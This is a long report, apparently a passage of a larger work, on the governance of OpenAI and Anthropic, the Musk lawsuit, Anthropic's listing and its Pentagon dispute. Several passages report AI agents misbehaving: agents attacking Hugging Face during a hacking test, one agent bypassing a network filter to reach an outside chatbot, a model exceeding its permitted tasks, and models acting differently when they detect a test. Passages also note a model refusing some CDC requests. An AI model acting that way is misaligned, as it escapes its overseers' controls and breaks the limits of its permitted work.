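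If AI turns out to be a very good business, the public purpose is probably better served by the 26% stake. If AI becomes transformative and OpenAI captures a large part of the gains, the cap would have given the nonprofit most of the money, as the founders intended. They relied on the cap lasting until then, but OpenAI renegotiated it while the nonprofit's claim was still distant. Someone could also try to renegotiate the warrant, which runs until 2040.

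### Conditions from two attorneys general

In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to object to the conversion in return for conditions detailed in the memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025).

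The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, through a special class of shares called Class N. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, to sell the business or its material assets, or to give other shareholders a vote on directors. The company must provide, free of charge, the staff, models and other resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what those are, the Foundation's board decides.

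On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation, which lets directors balance the two. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. Page Hedley, a former employee who had helped organise letters urging the attorneys general to block the deal, called the mission-only rule and the committee's power two "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

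These are real powers, and OpenAI's first plan included none of them. Two elected officials changed a major decision by one of the world's most valuable private companies, which suggests that people outside the small group have some say.

The value of the Foundation's powers depends on who holds them. At the time of the conversion, seven of its eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and a second director was due to leave the company's board within a year. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance, but it also means that the Foundation's directors are mostly supervising themselves when they supervise the company. (Anthropic relies on a separate trust for a similar purpose.) One of the seven is Paul Nakasone, a retired general who made the kind of move from the army into business that Mills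 described.

The memorandum also allows the Foundation's board to give up its Class N shares, and with them its control. The board must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control. The attorney general could use that time to go to court but has no automatic veto. The memorandum doesn't define "safety and security issues", so the directors themselves would probably decide whether something like OpenAI's Pentagon agreement counts as one. None of the conditions covers what executives spend on elections.

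Public Citizen had asked for more, arguing in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that the whole enterprise had functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, regardless of what the nonprofit formally controlled.

In *Built to benefit everyone*, the company's chair, Taylor (2025), announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to health research and protection against the risks of AI, but he set no deadline for spending it. He said the commitment built on the nonprofit's earlier People-First AI Fund, a $50 million programme equal to 0.2% of the new pledge. Most of the Foundation's wealth is stock in OpenAI, so it would probably have to sell shares or borrow against them to pay out $25 billion. Its ability to fund charitable work therefore depends on the company's share price, which gives even charitably minded directors a reason to care about profit.

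### What the court decided in Musk's case

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, in 2024. He claimed they had broken a charitable trust, meaning a binding duty to use his donations for the nonprofit's purpose, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to undo the 2025 conversion, remove Altman and award $150 billion in damages, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

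Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that in March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion before trial because she thought it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust had ever existed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026) describes her January 2026 decision to let the main claims go to trial.

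Nine jurors reached a unanimous verdict on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, and less than two hours of deliberation. The first question on the verdict form was whether Musk had sued too late. If the jurors answered yes, they were to skip the questions about OpenAI's conduct, and they answered yes on both claims. Mondaq's Chinese-language legal article *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that the jury was only advisory because of the kind of remedy Musk sought, so the decision belonged to the judge. She formally adopted the jury's finding on 20 May.

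Musk had three years to bring the charity claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim. Because he sued in August 2024, the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022. He said he had understood the full change only in 2023. OpenAI replied that he had been close enough to its early planning to know much sooner, and the jury agreed.

The court therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether Microsoft had helped. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors also never reached the defence that Musk's own attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business counted against him. As Schrager reported for the *Daily Journal*, the judge was already hearing evidence about remedies when the verdict came in. Musk's expert had spent an hour testifying, and attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

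Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal. The judge had told the court that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, and Fortune (2026) noted that such a finding of fact would be hard to overturn. There was also no final judgment to appeal, because his antitrust claims in the same case were still open. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter one for the charity claims alone, but when *Mondaq* described the case in the autumn, she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal. On 26 November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal.

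Two other disputes are easy to confuse with this one. The appeal described in IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* concerns an accusation by Musk's company xAI that OpenAI stole trade secrets. A trial due to start in Texas on 15 March 2027 concerns competition between chatbots. The remaining claims in the Oakland case went to mediation in July, according to MLex (2026).

If Musk's appeal fails, the attorneys general are the people most likely to raise the question of the charity's purpose again. Their agreement not to object depends on OpenAI having told them the truth, and both have said they will keep watching the company.

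### The pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The research organisation METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. According to its post *Path to Astra*, it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

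On 20 September an agent in another training run bypassed a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the wider pause to this incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. At the end of the month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to the tasks it was permitted to do.

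Both pauses followed incidents that could have led to lawsuits, stricter regulation and the loss of customers. A company that cared only about profit might well have done the same. OpenAI also started releasing Astra within a week of restarting its largest run, so it doesn't seem to have given up much by pausing.

The shelved model is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public had used it. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* that businesses now provide most of OpenAI's revenue, and few businesses would want an agent that exceeds its permissions. Annualised revenue rose 70% in the third quarter, despite the August pause. It would be clearer evidence of restraint if OpenAI held back a model that customers wanted and that exposed it to little legal risk.

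Evidence about who made these decisions would also help. If the Foundation's safety committee had forced the company to stop against its managers' wishes, that would show the structure works, but if the managers chose to stop, it shows only that they thought stopping was wise, and different managers might choose differently.

Restraint also carries a legal risk. AI users are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over their effort to "pace the frontier". According to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026), the users say this collaboration to slow AI development breaks antitrust law. A company that stops alone risks losing customers to its rivals, but companies that slow down together can avoid this. A joint slowdown could therefore be good for both safety and profits, and an outsider would have trouble telling which the companies wanted more.

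### The delayed stock listing

OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public has slipped into 2027. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported the likely delay in June and attributed it to Altman's hope for a $1 trillion valuation. That report came before the Hugging Face attack and before a September headline, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026), paired the delay with safety concerns.

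By 1 December OpenAI expected to go public in the first half of 2027. It was still trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

As long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, people who buy stock in the listing won't be able to vote out a director who puts safety ahead of earnings. But they will be able to sell, and a falling price would hurt both the Foundation and the employees who own shares. In November 2023 the board had enough votes to remove Altman but no way to make the staff stay.

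## Anthropic: a public-benefit company on the stock market

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, while OpenAI was still preparing to list. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started the company in 2021, promising to put safety first. It is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's company now is, but it has never been a charity, so the two attorneys general who used charity law to set conditions for OpenAI's conversion cannot use that law to set conditions for Anthropic.

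Anthropic relies instead on special classes of shares that stop outside investors from outvoting the people in charge and leave nearly all the important votes to seven founders and a small trust.

### Five classes of shares

Investors in the offering got Class A shares. Financial Express describes four other classes, based on the amended prospectus Anthropic filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator.

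| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, the founders' own company | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (a single share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Amazon, Google, the Public Benefit Fund | None on general matters | Yes |
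| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

General votes cover the election of the other three directors, shareholder proposals and, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records*, a possible sale of the company. Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each member has one vote in the LLC, so any four can direct the whole 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

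The seven founders also own Class A shares, which give each of them another 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. This brings their combined vote to about 61%. At the offering price, their holdings were worth about $139 billion, or roughly 9% of the company's $1.5 trillion valuation.

Class N shares are Class A shares without the votes, and they regain the votes when the holder sells them, explains the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The Public Benefit Fund holds this class, so whoever manages the fund cannot use its stock to influence the company. (At OpenAI, confusingly, Class N is the class that controls the board.)

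Anthropic designed the trust for five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and have experience in fields such as AI safety and national security. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The trust elects a majority of the board, but one of its four seats needs additional approval (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*).

### If shareholders want a release

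Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would bring in billions of dollars a year, and the trust's four directors want three more months of safety tests. A rival is about to release a similar model, and large outside shareholders want Anthropic to start selling its own now.

Holders of Class A shares other than the founders can't win a general vote even if they all agree, because together they have only about 39% of the votes. They have no say over the trust's four seats, and the founders decide who fills the other three.

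A lawsuit would probably fail as well. In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery held in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* that directors of an ordinary corporation must pursue only shareholders' wealth, while directors of a public benefit corporation must balance it against other people's interests (discussed in Gadinis, 2026, *Berkeley Law professor*). A shareholder who complained only that the delay had cost money would have a weak case.

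According to Sharma, an investor or group can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. A founder's 238 million shares make up 3.2% of Class A, so there are about 7.4 billion Class A shares. If these are nearly all the shares that count, a tenth would cost about $60 billion at the offering price. The trustees, the company and Founder LLC can enforce the agreement without meeting this threshold.

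The trust's directors therefore win this dispute. But as at OpenAI, shareholders can still sell, and the staff have a lot to lose if the price falls. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity. That averages about $44 million each, and a 10% fall in the share price would reduce their combined holdings by $23 billion on paper. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the stock price would react to costly safety decisions and give investors reasons to exert pressure.

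### If the founders and the trust disagree

The outcome is less certain if the founders want to release the model and the trust objects. Management would decide first. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out Anthropic's safety rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead.

The trust cannot directly dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so it has to work through the board. The trust's four directors could outvote the other three and order a delay. A board can ordinarily replace a chief executive who ignores it, and the trust can remove one of its own directors who won't vote its way. The trust's weak point is the seat that needs additional approval, because without that seat it has only three of the seven votes.

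It also isn't clear that a release has to go to the board. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on such a question.

If the trust's directors resisted, the founders could try to dissolve the trust. According to NPR, that requires the consent of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Four founders are enough to direct the Class F share, but any one founder can block the dissolution. The seven may well agree, though, because they have stayed together since founding the company.

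Much then depends on who counts as a voting shareholder. If the Class F share counts, the founders' 61% would decide the vote. But Tallarita describes the founders and employees joining forces against the trustees, and thezvi says they can overrule the trust together. This suggests that the founders need support from employees, who would vote through their Class E shares. Those votes depend almost entirely on how much stock employees have pledged to charity, so the employees with the most votes may have less to gain personally from a release.

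The trust wins unless all seven founders unite against it and win the shareholders' vote. Outside investors cannot force the model's release by themselves, but they might get it by supporting the founders. A shareholder vote at a listed company takes time to arrange, and the trust's directors could hold the model back in the meantime. But trustees who expected to lose might give in before the vote.

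Anthropic's employees could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but they have formal votes as well.

### What the protection costs

In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, even though a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could then end the trust. Since the listing, investors can do so only if every founder agrees. This better protects the trust from investors who want higher profits, but it also makes the founders harder to restrain.

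Anthropic justifies the new arrangement by saying that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In the same filing, it warns that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Founders with a majority of the votes can turn down a profitable but dangerous project without fearing that investors will replace them, while a fund manager who has to show good returns this year has less freedom to be patient. Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity.

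Anthropic has protected itself from shareholder pressure by concentrating control in a few people. The votes that would let the founders resist demands for an unsafe release also make it hard for anyone to correct them if they are wrong about what is safe. Davidson and colleagues' warning about coups applies to these founders too, because they lead a frontier AI project. Ordinary shareholders may be greedy, but they are a separate group from the managers, and at Anthropic they have lost most of their power to object.

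The trust is the main remaining check, so its independence matters. The founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", though he thought the founders' involvement might help preserve the mission.

Unlike the trustees, the directors can have a financial stake. A fund set up by Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock in the offering. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that handles board nominations. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies controlled this way.

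The founders' control will end eventually. Once most of them have gone, the Class F share disappears and the board divides into three groups, each serving three-year terms. An outsider would then need to win at least two rounds of elections to take over the board. The trust would gain power, and thezvi expects it to run the company, but thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

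### The money raised and promised

Anthropic's offering was the largest on record. According to Hindustan Times, investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion in total. About $79.4 billion of that went to the company. Almost all the rest went to the founders, who each sold about 3.4 million shares for $280 million and kept nearly 99% of their holdings. Anthropic raised another $26 billion by selling stock privately. Shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading, which valued the company at about $2 trillion.

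Anthropic already had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It reported a loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but about $72 billion of that was an accounting effect. It had borrowed money through notes that could convert into stock, and the amount it owed the noteholders rose with the stock's value. Its operations brought in more cash than they used.

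Anthropic's future bills are much larger. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* puts the company's total contractual obligations at $895.4 billion and estimates another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, and at that rate the contractual obligations equal more than 13 years of revenue.

Much of this money will go to companies that already own part of Anthropic. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses all the capacity. These two shareholders also sell Claude to their own customers, and 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through them, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, a Bulgarian report based on Reuters. *Anthropic's S-1*, by the trading platform Augment, also lists the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix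 as investors.

Class N shares keep Amazon and Google from voting on general matters, but a company that supplies Anthropic's computers and brings in nearly half its sales still has influence over it. Google also has mixed interests because it profits from Anthropic's success but sells Gemini, a rival to Claude.

Sharma suggests that boards test their safety promises by working out what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic's $895.4 billion in payments, spread evenly over ten years, would be about $22 billion a quarter, though the real payments will be uneven and may run for a different period. The offering, the private sale and the cash Anthropic held in June add up to about $237 billion, enough to cover those payments for more than two years with no revenue. Anthropic would also still have income from its existing models during a three-month delay to one model. It can therefore afford a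 short pause, which supports Amodei's claim that the listing puts it in a stronger position to do the right thing.

A long pause would be harder for Anthropic than a short one, because it signed contracts on the assumption that revenue would keep growing quickly, and customers who moved to a rival might not come back. Shareholders can't make the company hurry, but no share structure can remove the pressure to meet those contracts.

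### Claude Mythos and the pledge to pause

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On 9 June it gave everyone access to Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards against dangerous uses. Only selected partners can use the original Mythos. In their letter to investors, the founders say they held back their most capable model, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors".

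This and Anthropic's refusal of some of the Pentagon's terms are better evidence of the company's aims than a mission statement. But caution also helps its business, as it helps OpenAI's. Anthropic's biggest customers include banks, insurers and drug companies, and Gadinis argues that the company sells them trust and predictability.

The Mythos decision also didn't test the new structure, because the founders and the trust agreed. Gadinis told NPR that they made the decision when they felt ahead of their rivals.

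Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, tied safety tests to what its models could do, and the company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped this pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

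There is a reasonable argument for this. If Anthropic stopped while it was behind, less careful companies might build the same thing anyway, and Anthropic would have less influence over how they did so. But every company that isn't clearly ahead can use the same argument, and if they all did, none of them would stop. A promise to pause only when in the lead is also easier to keep, since the leader can lose some time and still be first. Anthropic held back Mythos in exactly the situation where its new policy still called for restraint.

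The policy puts one limit on this reasoning. If Anthropic relies heavily on the claim that its model adds little to the danger other companies already pose, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. This gives the trust a direct veto over such releases, in addition to its power through the board. Sharma calls this and the policy's other controls substantive safeguards, but asks who makes sure that the company gets the approvals before it goes ahead.

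Anthropic may find the restraint harder to keep up when it is behind its competitors. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi considers slow for Anthropic and attributes partly to customers preferring OpenAI's models.

### The promise to pace development

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called it reckless to build AI too fast, but argued that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but the other two depend on rivals and governments.

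On thezvi's reading, Anthropic took the same position in its prospectus and didn't offer to slow down alone. The company described using AI to build better AI as central to its business and said it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. According to NPR, METR found in November that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, mainly because the company's researchers were using AI tools.

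On the day of the listing, Amodei went further than the policy or the prospectus. He said Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not yield to business or political pressure. He didn't make this promise conditional on Anthropic being ahead, or on rivals doing the same. Taken literally, it restores much of what the company had dropped in February.

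If Amodei broke that promise, the trust's directors would be best placed to stop him, but only if they knew about the danger. Gadinis considers this the weakest part of Anthropic's system. The company warns investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that it doesn't monitor every deployment, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. In corporate scandals such as Enron and FTX, insiders knew about the problems long before outsiders did. The evaluators Amodei has promised would be most useful if they could report to the trust's directors without going through the managers whose decisions they are checking.

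## The Pentagon's terms for using AI, from Project Maven to the Anthropic dispute

The US armed forces get much of their AI from private companies, and each contract has to settle how the military may use it. In 2018 Google gave up one contract after its employees objected. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, then tried to drive the company out of defence work.

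### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. The software used machine learning to find and label vehicles, buildings and people in the footage, so analysts could go straight to the relevant parts. It didn't fire weapons, but software that picks out a truck for an analyst can also help someone choose that truck as a target.

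Google was one of the contractors. In April 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should stay out of the business of war. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. About a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June managers told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and six days later Pichai published AI principles. In them, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms, but said it would still work with the armed forces in other areas.

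Maven continued without Google, with Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military and intelligence customers, taking over much of the work. Amazon and Microsoft won parts of it. By May 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion, and Maven had grown from a tool for labelling video into a system that commanders use to combine intelligence and select targets.

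Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, after six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. In December 2025, Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff.

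The protest changed Google's decision within two months, but its effect wore off. The pledge was only company policy, so managers could delete it. Employees would have had to protest again to stop them, and Google had become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with Israel. A refusal by Google would also have had less effect, because several other companies were by then selling AI of similar quality to the armed forces. We can't tell from one case how long staff pressure usually lasts, but it probably fades unless employees secure something managers can't revoke alone, such as a contract term or a law.

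### Contracts for "any lawful use"

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were worth up to $200 million each. For the 2026 financial year, it asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, such as drones that operate with little human control. That is nearly 17 times the combined maximum of the four agreements, though much of the money was for aircraft and vessels. The terms of the smaller contracts are still important because an AI model could eventually help to direct those machines.

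Anthropic was already a trusted supplier. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had given the company a top secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic reached some of these customers through Palantir, which had replaced Google on Maven.

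Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person making the decision. Anthropic could not enforce these limits by technical means or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow the terms.

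In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that to join GenAI.mil it had to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

The dispute was about harmful uses that the law might allow, not about whether Anthropic could overrule the law. For example, companies sell records of where people's phones have been, and US agencies have bought such data without a warrant. A team of analysts could never read a whole city's records, but an AI model might combine them into a profile of every resident. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

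### Two limits and a deadline

Starting in December 2025, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contracts with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, an objection that might disappear as models improve. It objected to mass surveillance partly for a technical reason, that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, but mainly because it thought a democracy should not permit it.

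Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. His complaint about this was reasonable, because although Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, a commander in the middle of an operation would have been waiting for a company's permission. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

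Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's capabilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to the armed forces and indispensable to them.

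Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, though he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the armed forces from doing business with Anthropic.

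This last order went much further than a refusal to buy. A company that made aircraft parts for the air force and used Claude to write advertisements for its civilian customers would have had to give up either the air force work or Claude. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised such an order. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns about them.

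The formal letter followed on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach an agreement.

Anthropic had therefore risked far more than a contract worth up to $200 million. It refused two days after learning of the threatened designation, and it had not given in by late November. This is good evidence that the company was not simply maximising its revenue. The dispute may have helped its reputation, but its leaders could hardly have counted on that being worth billions of dollars.

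### What the rival companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons. These terms resemble Anthropic's two limits, but Altman also said that the Pentagon already reflected both principles in law and policy. If a contract forbids only what the law and Pentagon policy already forbid, its limits change whenever they do, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would stay in place.

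OpenAI said it would also keep control of its own safety systems and run its models through the cloud. If so, it had a technical control that Anthropic lacked, while Anthropic asked for a firmer promise. Either could be the better protection, because a promise is hard to check when the customer's work is secret, and a company can be slow to use a technical control against an important customer. Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to staff that *The Information* published.

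Musk's xAI had also accepted the Pentagon's wording for classified work in February. The companies have not published their full contracts, so outsiders cannot compare the terms line by line.

*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) describes a June memo in which Trump required all suppliers to get approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on. The rule addresses the fear that a company might interfere with an operation, without singling out Anthropic.

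The Pentagon kept using Claude, including for operations in the war with Iran, while it looked for replacements. In September, Michael's office said that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic's models and that it expected to finish the move by the end of the month.

### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had used two statutes to designate Anthropic, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. Most of its claims went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. The newer statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives a company 60 days to take its case directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

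Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it on 25 September.

| | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert a system | The same kinds of sabotage, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
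| Is an openly declared limit enough? | No | Yes, if the supplier trains it into the product |
| Was it unlawful retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

On retaliation, Lin first asked whether Anthropic's public statements had been a substantial reason for the government's actions. In his memo making the case for the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology. The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without going public. It did not persuade Lin, who noted that the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years, had granted the company security clearances during that time, and had never recorded a supply chain concern.

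Lin also found that the statute did not apply to Anthropic, because Congress wrote it to guard against enemies who secretly tamper with equipment, and Anthropic had argued openly about a contract. The Pentagon had also failed to follow its own rules, which call for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with the company. Lin's order left the Pentagon free to use the usual channels to stop buying Claude. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's directive had exceeded his constitutional powers.

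The D.C. Circuit had been more cautious from the beginning, refusing in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

In the September ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the word "manipulate", reasoning that Anthropic had manipulated how Claude worked by training it not to do certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority looked at what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of its motives. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail, according to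 Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the majority found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited past refusals by the model. Lin's order describes one such case from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

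Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* that she had called the Pentagon's actions a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. Constantin writes that in her dissent she read the 2018 law narrowly and said that its history concerns hostile states, rather than a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

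Both courts could be right about what each statute covers, because "any person" is plainly broader than "an adversary". But the majority's reading is awkward because nearly every commercial AI model is trained to refuse some requests, so a defence secretary could apply the same reasoning to OpenAI or Google. The label would then depend more on whether the secretary trusted the company than on its product.

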